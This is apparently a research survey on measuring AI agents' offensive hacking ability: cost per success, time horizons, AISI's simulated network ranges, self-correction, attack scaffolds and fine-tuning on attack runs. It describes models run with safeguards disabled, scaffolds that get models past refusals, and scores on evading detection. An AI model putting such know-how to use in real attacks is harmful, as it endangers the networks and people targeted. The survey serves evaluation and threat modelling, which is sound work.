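AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. If each run costs $10 and an agent succeeds in 5% of them, a success costs $200 on average. However, $200 pays for 20 runs, and the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 59 runs, or $590.

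Irregular gives two examples from tests of a leading model. The model solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. It solved a network attack challenge in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved.

These costs can be very uncertain when successes are rare. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If that was the whole sample, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be from about $190 to $38,000. When an agent never succeeds, there is no cost per success to report. In that case, Irregular wants evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up, because failing after $10,000 is much stronger evidence of inability than failing after $2.

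The cost of a success also depends on when the evaluator stops each run. With a very short limit, almost every run fails, so each success is expensive. A longer limit lowers the cost at first, then raises it as more money goes to runs that are stuck. AISI and Irregular both found this dip on their difficult challenges.

The token limit with the highest success rate therefore does not always give an attacker the most successes per token. In AISI's example of 5% success with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, the short runs use at most 40 million tokens per success, while the long runs use at least about 117 million if failed runs use their whole budget. An attacker with many similar targets might prefer the short runs, but one who wants a particular target may need the long runs, because the 5% could come entirely from a few easy tasks.

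Irregular recommends the measure for attackers who can reset their target or choose among many targets. When an attacker has only one chance at a target, the success rate matters more than the cost. The measure also leaves out what an attacker would have to spend to avoid detection.

Where cost is the main obstacle, the amount is often small. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents solved most of the challenges for less than $10 each. Prices also fall quickly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two models' costs on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28 at the developer's advertised prices. A capability threshold that relies on an attack being too expensive would need frequent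 revision.

### Time horizons

Evaluators often summarise progress with a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, uses a probability of 80%. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed at that rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others.

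AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task for these estimates, partly to keep results comparable over time and partly because the best models succeed so often without the limit that AISI could not calculate a horizon. It says the limit understates what the models can do.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, its estimate was 8 months. The horizon would grow almost sixfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with almost threefold at the older one. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

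Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI could no longer measure their horizons. It had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Even with the 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, evaluators need tasks that the model sometimes fails. AISI had too few of those to tell whether progress had sped up again or only these two models had jumped ahead.

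In the mid-2026 follow-up, AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, and one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The estimate for the frontier rose from about 2 hours to 14. The fitted trend for models from the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 3 months. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it is longer than the longest task AISI described in May, so it probably depends on extending the fitted curve beyond the data.

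A fixed token limit affects long tasks most because they need more tokens. AISI found that a task that takes a human ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, though this varies a lot. If tokens were the only obstacle, a budget 20 times as large should let agents complete tasks at least 20 times as long. The horizons rose only six- or sevenfold, which suggests that many of the remaining failures have other causes.

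Estimates from outside AISI also give doubling times of about half a year. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) put the doubling time at about 5 months and found that the best models of mid-2025 succeeded half the time on 6-minute tasks. In spring 2026 the firm Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*. Lyptus allowed 2 million tokens per task. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best models Lyptus tested succeeded half the time on 3.2-hour tasks, and that ten security professionals helped set the task times. These horizons are not directly comparable with AISI's, which use 80% reliability, because a model can handle longer tasks at 50%.

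As models have improved, small, self-contained challenges have become even less useful for measuring the most capable ones. AISI has turned to harder simulated networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled beat the hardest of these networks in every completed run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the company's 22 small challenges at least once. It also solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, which are built from real software and hardware with no planted flaws, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successful runs cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same price per token. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, so FrontierCyber can still measure further progress.

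## Correcting course during a simulated network attack

An agent can solve a small hacking challenge by having the right idea at the start. But to attack a whole network, it must use what it finds on one machine to attack the next, and some of its attempts will fail. Results from AISI's cyber ranges are therefore the best public evidence on in-context learning in hacking, although AISI did not design the ranges to measure it.

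### The first completed attacks

AISI's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The attack has 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to full control of it. An agent may use up to 100 million tokens per run, twice the limit in AISI's longest CTF attempts. AISI reported in July 2026 that a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85.

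In AISI's April evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. The three finished runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its other seven must have averaged about 18. Its failed runs therefore got little further than an average Opus 4.6 run, and most of the gain came from the three finished runs.

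In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. The difference could be due to chance. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, ten attempts with each would produce a gap of three or more successes about 26% of the time.

AISI's industrial range, "Cooling Tower", provides clearer evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better. The first version failed to finish it, but AISI noted that it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

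Reports differ on how often OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 2 completions in 10 attempts, while AISI's May post gives 3. The Digital Watch article also says that no model had yet finished Cooling Tower, so it must describe an earlier stage of the testing, and AISI may have rerun or rescored some attempts. The discrepancy hardly matters because, with only ten attempts, either result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 7% and 55%.

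Open-weight models have followed some months behind. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still placed it significantly below the newest leading models.

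### A report of agents that could not recover

Two months before the first completed attack, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a much less alarming conclusion about self-correction in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Their team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory ran agents on Cybench, the collection of competition challenges on which the Princeton agent had solved fewer than 3 of 40. The agents quickly solved challenges of low and medium difficulty but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

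The team also found that the agents typically showed "first-try success". They solved a challenge with their first approach or not at all, because they failed to debug their work or switch strategy after an error. If current agents still behaved like this, in-context learning would deserve little weight in a threat model.

This finding probably differs from AISI's mostly because AISI tested newer models. Liu, Yu and colleagues included only models available by the end of January 2026, and every model that has finished an AISI range came later. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they tested, also attempted The Last Ones in five runs with the full 100 million tokens and did not finish. Neither did GPT-5.1 Codex or GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released shortly before and after the GPT-5.2 in the Shanghai report. For models of that generation, the two sets of results roughly agree, and they fit AISI's explanation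 of why older models gained little from larger budgets.

In AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, released two months apart, attacked the same range with the same budget. Only Mythos Preview finished, and a larger budget cannot explain that difference.

A model needs a large token budget to recover from mistakes in a long attack. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens and expected it to go further with more. But the weaker models show that a large budget is not enough. Extra tokens are of little use to a model that has stopped making progress, as GLM-5.2 had after step 11.

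The effect of the tasks is harder to judge. A range demands more recovery than a CTF because it is longer, but it may also make recovery easier. AISI deliberately made The Last Ones vulnerable, and an agent stuck on one machine may be able to look at another. A Cybench challenge often depends on one central insight, and an agent that misses it has nothing else to try. Running the newest models on Cybench under the Shanghai team's conditions would help to settle this, although those models might now solve so many challenges right away that there would be few failures to recover from.

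### Making fewer mistakes or recovering from them

A newer model may get further because it recovers better from mistakes or because it makes fewer of them. We can't tell which from the number of completed attacks, as a simplified calculation shows.

Suppose the 32 steps are equally hard and independent, and an agent gets each one right on its first try 80% of the time. If it never recovers from a mistake, it finishes the whole attack with probability 0.8³², or less than 0.1%. If it recovers from 80% of its mistakes, it gets through each step with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 96%, and finishes with probability 0.96³², or 27%. So a long attack is practically impossible for an agent that is often wrong and cannot correct itself.

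A second agent that never recovers from a mistake but gets each step right on the first try 96% of the time would also finish 27% of its runs. AISI's result of 3 in 10 for Mythos Preview fits both agents equally well. The first agent would be a strong case of in-context learning, while the second agent's success would come mainly from what it had learned in training.

By the same arithmetic, a modest improvement at each step can look dramatic over a whole run. An agent would finish 60% of runs instead of 30% if its chance of getting through each step rose from 96.3% to 98.4%. Real steps are not equally hard, though, and agents tend to stall at particular ones. AISI warns that a stalled model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may be unable to sustain a long plan.

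Every completed attack must have involved some in-context learning, because a model cannot know in advance how a private simulated network is laid out or which passwords it contains. It has to learn these details during the run and use them later. This is a modest form of learning that doesn't require the model to change a failed approach, which is the ability Liu, Yu and colleagues found missing. The Last Ones gives only indirect evidence of that ability.

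### A network without a planted route

The strongest public evidence that agents now revise their approach comes from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path that AISI had put there for models to find (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), but Zero Energy had none. The agents' objective was to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems, and they received no instructions on how to do it.

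GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The agents' methods matter more here than their score. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the agents formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built and repaired tools. To repair a tool, an agent has to notice that it does not work, find out why and change it, which is the kind of debugging the Shanghai team did not see.

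AISI had not observed this behaviour in any earlier range. The completions of The Last Ones are therefore weaker evidence of self-correction than they first appear, since known techniques were apparently enough to complete it. The agent could have relied on prior knowledge for most of the route, filling in names and passwords as it went.

Two other explanations are weaker for Zero Energy than for the earlier ranges. The agents succeeded in all 12 runs, so they did not need retries between runs, and luck across many attempts cannot explain the result. They are also less likely to have succeeded just by remembering a standard attack path, because nobody had planted one. But the evidence only describes what the agents did, and does not show how often they would have succeeded without learning from their failed experiments.

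GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The 2.5-million-token limit that AISI uses for its time horizons would have stopped such a run after about 3% of its tokens. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Much longer runs may have lost time to dead ends and then recovered, or the fastest may have been lucky in what it tried first.

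Several conditions made the attack easier than AISI had intended. A configuration error initially gave the agents too much access to internal systems, although they still lacked login credentials. Zorz adds that AISI had turned off a Windows security feature for technical reasons and that the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 points out that a smaller network has fewer ways in but is easier to navigate.

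AISI plans to test two starting points separately in the next version, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. This would distinguish an agent's ability to break in from its ability to move around afterwards, but would not by itself distinguish learning during the run from the model's prior knowledge.

### How to isolate learning within a run

To attribute a gain to in-context learning, evaluators would have to change only what the agent can learn from. They could save a copy of the network and the agent's working text just after a failed action, then continue from that point many times, removing the record of the failure in half of the runs. The model, tools, remaining budget and state of the network would be identical at the start of every run, so any difference in later success would come from having read about the failure.

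A record of earlier failures will not necessarily help an agent correct course. When Bai and colleagues withheld notes on earlier failures from some retries at web tasks, the success rate rose on one set of tasks. A record of failures within a single run could likewise keep an agent pursuing a bad idea.

Evaluators could also count recoveries in the trajectories. For each failed action, they would record whether the agent repeated it, tried something unrelated or changed its approach in a way that the error message justified. Only the third is clearly learning. An agent that tries unrelated things until one works is searching within its run, and it will also succeed if its budget is long enough.

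The evaluation needs a separate control for the model's prior knowledge. One option is to ask the model for a plan before it sees the network, then check how much of its eventual route was already in the plan. If the agent mostly follows that plan, the run reflects its training more than anything it learned during the attack. Networks whose components behave in unfamiliar ways would make the test stricter, because a memorised approach would fail and the agent would have to find out how the components work.

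The scaffold can also produce recovery that seems to come from the model. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the consultancy Booz Allen ranked Claude Sonnet 5 15th out of 18 models as a hacking threat. The same model rivalled Mythos once the firm paired it with attack software, which helps a model adapt and recover from failure, among other things. In a range, a tool that detects errors and prompts the model to try again would raise the number of completed steps even if the model had become no better at learning from its errors.

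An agent's progress can also persist on the target system. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using what a different model had already achieved on the same system. An evaluator who fails to reset the network between runs could mistake the benefit of this earlier work for skill. Defenders face a related risk, because an agent that fails halfway can make the next agent's work easier if nobody cleans up after it.

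None of AISI's range results comes from a comparison of this kind. The results support the claim that the newest agents can sustain a long attack and, in Zero Energy, revise failed approaches. They do not give a number of steps or percentage points that threat modelers could attribute to in-context learning.

### When mistakes have a price

In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the agent starts with access and faces no defenders or penalties for raising alarms, so a mistake only wastes tokens. Zero Energy is closer to a defended network because its machines have automated protection, but no security team was watching or responding.

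This matters more for an agent that recovers from mistakes than for one that avoids them. The two imaginary agents described earlier each finished 27% of their runs. If every mistake now has a 10% chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack, the agent that never recovers still finishes 27%, because any mistake already ended its run. The agent that relies on recovery now has a 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 94.4% chance of getting through each step, and finishes only 16% of its runs. Testing the two agents on an undefended range would not reveal this difference.

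Recovery can still help an attacker when a defender is present, since some real attackers succeed despite making a good deal of noise. How much it helps depends on how quickly the defender notices and reacts, which the current ranges cannot measure.

Irregular's tests suggest that stealth has not improved along with other attack skills. On its small challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 100% of the network attack simulations, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored only 52% on evading detection, compared with 51%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not compromise fully hardened targets. The stealth comparison covers only two models, but it is consistent with stealth having no verifier.

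RAND argues that evaluations must now include active defenders, because ranges without them may soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. Zero Energy, which AISI spent five months building and securing, is already too easy to distinguish between two models. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected it to stay difficult for much longer. Adding defenders would make ranges difficult again and show whether agents can correct course after someone else has seen their mistake, the kind of recovery that matters most to an organisation with a working security team.

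## The software and tools around the model

If most of a hacking agent's ability came from its scaffold, publishing that one program could spread the ability widely. If stronger models need little scaffolding, testing the model with basic tools would reveal most of the danger.

### Interactive tools and a plain agent

Early results on InterCode CTF, the high-school challenges in the Princeton study, seemed to show that a good scaffold mattered a lot. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) lists the scores. In 2023 the benchmark's creators reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks. In 2024 Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 it attempted. Later that year, Abramovich and colleagues reached 72 of 100 with EnIGMA, a scaffold that let the model use interactive tools such as debuggers, which stay open and wait for more input.

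An agent built by Turtayev and colleagues then solved 81 of 85 tasks without interactive tools. It ran ordinary commands, wrote brief reasoning before each one, and made a plan partway through. It had up to five attempts per task.

The gap between 72% and 95% overstates the difference between the two agents. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available. If EnIGMA solved none of those 15, it solved 72 of the other 85, or 85%, which closes more than half of the gap. Repeated attempts also raise scores. In the team's tests of a simpler agent, GPT-4 solved 40 tasks with one attempt at each and 53 with ten. Interactive tools were therefore not necessary for a high score, but the only way to measure how much they contributed to EnIGMA's score would be to run it without them.

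The team also changed one part of its own agent at a time. Removing either the planning step or the extra security software reduced the number of tasks solved from 81 to 78, a difference small enough to be chance. Among the software changes, removing a feature that made the model write its commands in a fixed format lowered the score most, to 73. Swapping the main model for a smaller one lowered it to 71. The agent also submitted flags that belonged to other tasks, so the models had probably seen some of the answers in training. The scaffold makes little difference on tasks whose answers the model already remembers.

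### Incalmo and attacks on whole networks

The scaffold made a very large difference in attacks that cross several machines. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested a scaffold of the same name on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. With Incalmo, the model chooses high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs carry them out. The comparison agent used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, but wrote every command itself, following instructions the team had prepared with an expert.

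Each agent had five trials per network and succeeded on a network if it obtained at least one critical file or machine in any trial. Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks and the comparison agent on 3. Luck cannot explain the gap, since Incalmo succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks. But it obtained every critical file and machine on only 9 networks, and none of the 40 had defenders or weaknesses that weren't already publicly known.

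The researchers removed parts of Incalmo and tested the result with ten models on ten of these networks. When they replaced the high-level tasks with 19 smaller actions, no model succeeded on any network. When they removed the services that report what the model has found and which routes are open, models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. In another test, on three networks, a language model replaced the conventional programs that carry out all five kinds of task, and the agent failed every time. Most of Incalmo's advantage therefore came from ready-made programs that carry out the tasks reliably. Experts had written part of the attack skill into the scaffold, so the model mainly had to plan.

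Later models needed this help less. Anthropic reported that none of the models in an early round of tests completed an attack on any of ten networks without Incalmo. In a later Anthropic evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on some networks with only a command line, while Sonnet 3.5 had needed Incalmo. About a year separates the two models, so Incalmo let models succeed on those networks roughly a year earlier than they could have without it.

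Incalmo did much worse outside its own test networks. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran it with GPT-5 on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines, where it stalled during the first survey and found nothing. They blame its rigid task structure. Anthropic had already noted that the developers built some of Incalmo's tools for the research scenarios, and that threatening real networks would require new ones.

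### Access and adaptation

A scaffold can help a model in two ways, and studies often report their combined effect as one number. It gives the model access, meaning the ability to run commands, use security tools and submit an answer. It can also help the model adapt by tracking what the agent has found, returning useful feedback or prompting it to abandon a dead end. Any serious attacker will give an agent basic access, so a threat model can assume it. But a large overall gain from scaffolding does not show how much of that gain came from better adaptation.

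The most thorough study of scaffold components illustrates the problem, although it did not test hacking. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested every combination of five components (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and self-review), 32 in all, on factual questions and school mathematics.

To divide the credit, Liu calculated Shapley values, which come from game theory. A component's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over every order in which someone could add the five components. If v(S) is the score with a set of components S, the value of component i is

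φ(i) = the average, over all orders, of v(S with i) − v(S),

where S is the set of components added before i.

With a small Llama model on the factual questions, tool use contributed 0.177 to a score that runs from 0 to 1. Structured reasoning contributed 0.028, self-review 0.004, memory −0.016 and planning −0.029. Tool use makes up 70% of the total if the minus signs are ignored. All five components together raised the score by 0.163, which is less than tool use contributed, because the combined effect of the other four was slightly negative. Over ten repeated runs, an agent with tools alone scored 0.233 and one with all five components scored 0.177.

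However, Liu's tool component also included the command for submitting an answer. An agent without it might know the answer but have no proper way to give it, so the 70% probably reflects access more than adaptation. The agents also had at most four steps per question, which left little opportunity for planning or memory to help. With a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, adding the other four components to tool use raised the score only from 0.396 to 0.398.

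In hacking, the balance between access and adaptation seems to depend on the length of the attack. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) added the parts of their own scaffold, PentestGPT v2, one after another to a plain agent running GPT-5.2. They tested each version on XBOW, a set of 104 short web challenges, and on GOAD, a simulated company network with five machines.

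| Version of the agent | XBOW challenges solved | GOAD machines compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent with a command line | 54% | 2 of 5 |
| With security tools and reference material | 68% | 2 of 5 |
| With planning that estimates which routes are worth pursuing | 77% | 3 of 5 |
| With memory stored outside the model's working text | 85% | 4 of 5 |

Tools brought the largest single gain on the short challenges and none on the network, where only planning and memory helped. The network result is based on two machines, and adding the parts in another order might have changed how much each one appeared to help. Still, the result fits the team's study of 200 failed runs by older agents. Most failures on short tasks came from missing tools or wrong commands, while most on the network came from poor planning or forgotten findings, such as a password the agent had discovered earlier.

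*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin et al., 2026) separates access from adaptation more cleanly, on a task related to finding vulnerabilities. The agent reads a real program's source code and must construct an input that makes the program take a particular branch, which doesn't require an exploit. Each agent tried the same 60 tasks with and without a tool that reported how close its input had come to reaching the branch. For seven models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, this feedback raised the average success rate from 19.3% to 36.4%.

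The benefit of feedback depended heavily on the scaffold. Without feedback, the open-weight model GLM-5.1 solved 1.7% of tasks both in Claude Code and in Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold. With feedback, it solved 23.3% in Claude Code but still only 1.7% in Terminus 2. Asking for feedback more often did not guarantee better results. Kimi K2.6 typically checked its progress about 25 times per task in Terminus 2 and solved 3.7% of tasks, while in its developer's own scaffold it typically checked 4 times and solved 16.7%. Shi and colleagues did not test which feature of the scaffolds made the difference.

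Access can also depend on whether the model refuses the task. On the university network, two of the scaffolds that Lin and colleagues tried produced nothing because their models refused. The same models did not refuse in ARTEMIS, the team's own scaffold. Avoiding refusals may matter more to an attacker than any improvement in planning.

### Whether scaffolds matter less for newer models

If scaffolds matter less for stronger models, those models' scores should vary less from one scaffold to another. Deng and colleagues looked for this by running five existing hacking agents on several models. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) tested a mid-level model in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges. Outside hacking, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed published results on fixing software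 bugs (SWE-bench Verified) and command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0). The table gives the lowest and highest success rates for each model.

| Kind of task | Study | Model | Lowest and highest scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, XBOW | Deng and colleagues | GPT-4o | 27% and 39% |
| Hacking, XBOW | Deng and colleagues | GPT-5 | 40% and 49% |
| Hacking, Cybench | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | alias2-mini | 21% and 45% |
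| Reaching a branch in a program | Shi and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 | 4% and 35% |
| Fixing software bugs | Guo and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34% and 54% |
| Fixing software bugs | Guo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73% and 78% |
| Command-line work | Guo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% and 76% |

Deng and colleagues say that the differences between hacking agents shrank by over half from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The gap between the highest and lowest scores did fall by about half as a share of the lowest score, from 44% (12 points over 27) to 22.5% (9 points over 40). In percentage points, it shrank by only a quarter. It did not shrink further with GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, when four of the agents scored between 50% and 61%.

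The plain agent scored 54% with the same model, and two of the four specialised agents did worse. Their designers had built them to compensate for weaknesses of earlier models, such as short context windows and poor knowledge of security tools, and this helped little or not at all with a newer model. But PentestGPT v2 scored 85%, so a scaffold designed for other weaknesses could still make a large difference. PentestGPT v2's developers ran this comparison themselves, so a test by another team would be stronger evidence.

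In the survey by Guo and colleagues, the range of bug-fixing scores across scaffolds also narrowed, from 20 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 4 with Opus 4 and 4.5. A scaffold of roughly 100 lines came within a point of a much richer one. Part of the narrowing is an artefact, because the survey covers six scaffolds for the older model and only three for the two newer ones, and a smaller sample tends to have a smaller range.

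On command-line work, score differences between scaffolds remain wide even for recent models. Among 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. These scores come from a public leaderboard where teams also use different prompts and settings, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gap.

How much the scaffold matters seems to depend as much on the difficulty of the test as on the age of the model. On the bug-fixing tasks, most of which Claude Opus 4.5 solves, two scaffolds differed by less than a point. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that the model scored 45.9% in one scaffold and 55.4% in another on a harder set. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that two scaffolds solved one and six of 50 mobile programming tasks (2% and 12%). These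 comparisons involve different pairs of scaffolds, but they suggest that similar scores on an easy test are weak evidence of similar scores on harder work.

Lin and colleagues saw the same contrast when they tested GPT-5 on hacking tasks in different scaffolds. It solved 48.6% of Cybench challenges in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a simpler scaffold. That gap corresponds to one challenge out of 37. On the live university network, where the score rewards severe and technically difficult findings, GPT-5 earned 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 19.4 in CyAgent.

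The live result is less dramatic when measured in valid findings (6, 4 and 4), and each scaffold ran with GPT-5 only once. ARTEMIS was still working at the end of the ten hours that counted, while Codex stopped within 20 minutes and CyAgent within two hours. Keeping a model working is a benefit of a scaffold, but an attacker might get some of that benefit by restarting the other agents.

Budgets also make the results of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues harder to interpret. The scaffold with the lowest score stopped each run at $10 or 100 turns, and its runs cost $727 in total, compared with $5,122 for one of the two best. The team chose a mid-level model because it expected a leading one to reduce the differences between scaffolds. Four different scaffolds working in parallel solved 19 challenges when they shared their findings and 17 when they did not, while the best scaffold alone solved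 15. The researchers did not run the best scaffold four times, so the gain from 15 to 17 could come from more attempts.

### Copied scaffolds and stronger models

One view is that scaffolds spread dangerous skills, because experts need to write a scaffold only once. Incalmo is the best evidence for this. Its developers published the code, and their most expensive experiment cost about $15. Small models using Incalmo succeeded on nine of ten networks, while larger models in the comparison agent succeeded on two. Someone who could not have designed the attack could run Incalmo with a cheap model. Booz Allen's result for Claude Sonnet 5 suggests that attack software can help newer models too.

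The opposing view is that elaborate scaffolds are a temporary aid. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes an agent with only 630 lines of code, while the core code of three other hacking agents was 3 to 15 times as long. With either Claude Opus 4.7 or the much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, the agent took over all three domains (groups of machines under common administration) of the GOAD network in three of five runs. Happe and Cito observe that researchers have gradually replaced complex scaffolds with simpler ones and better models, and they expect a given task to need less and less scaffolding. If they are right, an unskilled attacker will eventually need only the model.

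A short scaffold can still matter a lot. In trial runs by Happe and Cito, an even simpler general-purpose agent broke into GOAD but did not progress to a multi-stage attack. Deng and colleagues tested an earlier version of Cochise on GOAD, also with Gemini 3 Flash, and it compromised only two of the five machines. Since the model was the same, the later success must have come from changes to the scaffold or from different test conditions.

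The two views conflict less if a scaffold is seen as a temporary advantage. It lets a weaker model do now what a stronger one may later do with basic tools, and the advantage lasts until the attacker can get the stronger model. It lasts longer for attackers limited to small or open-weight models, and Happe and Cito likewise expect specialised scaffolds to stay useful for small models. An evaluator who tests a small or open-weight model only with basic tools could badly underestimate what attackers can do with it.

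The remaining disagreement is about long attacks. Deng and colleagues argue that models will not learn to judge which routes are worth pursuing just by becoming more capable, so scaffolds that help with this will remain useful. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy suggests that the newest models manage long attacks much better, but it does not show how much the scaffold contributed.

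Copying a scaffold also gives an attacker only the skills its developers thought to include. Those skills can be of little use on an unfamiliar target, as Incalmo's failure on the university network shows. An unskilled attacker could not adapt the scaffold to such a target, but an agent might do so itself, as in *CyberEvolver*, so stronger models may remove this limit.

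## Training a model on recorded attempts

In the Princeton study, fine-tuning the model on records of 33 of the agent's own successful attempts had little measurable effect. Other teams have trained on far more records. Some found no clear gain, while others more than doubled their models' success rates.

### Gains from 486 and 9,464 successful runs

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 on 486 runs in which other models had captured a flag. A companion study, *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), trained the same models on 9,464 synthetic runs, in which language models simulated both the attacker and the target. The table shows the share of challenges each model solved in a single attempt.

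| Benchmark | Model size | Untrained | After CTF-Dojo | After Cyber-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode (high school) | 8B | 41.8% | 53.8% | 64.8% |
| InterCode | 14B | 60.4% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| InterCode | 32B | 65.9% | 83.5% | 82.4% |
| NYU CTF (university) | 8B | 1.6% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| NYU CTF | 14B | 2.6% | 5.7% | 9.9% |
| NYU CTF | 32B | 4.7% | 10.4% | 13.5% |
| Cybench (professional) | 8B | 5.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
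| Cybench | 14B | 12.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Cybench | 32B | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

All 18 trained scores are higher than the untrained ones, which luck alone would be unlikely to produce. Over all 323 challenges, CTF-Dojo raised the success rate by 5.6 points for the two smaller models and 9.9 for the largest. Cyber-Zero raised it by 9 to 11.4 points. Individual gains are less certain, since the 14B model's extra 5.0 points on Cybench represent only two more solved challenges out of 40.

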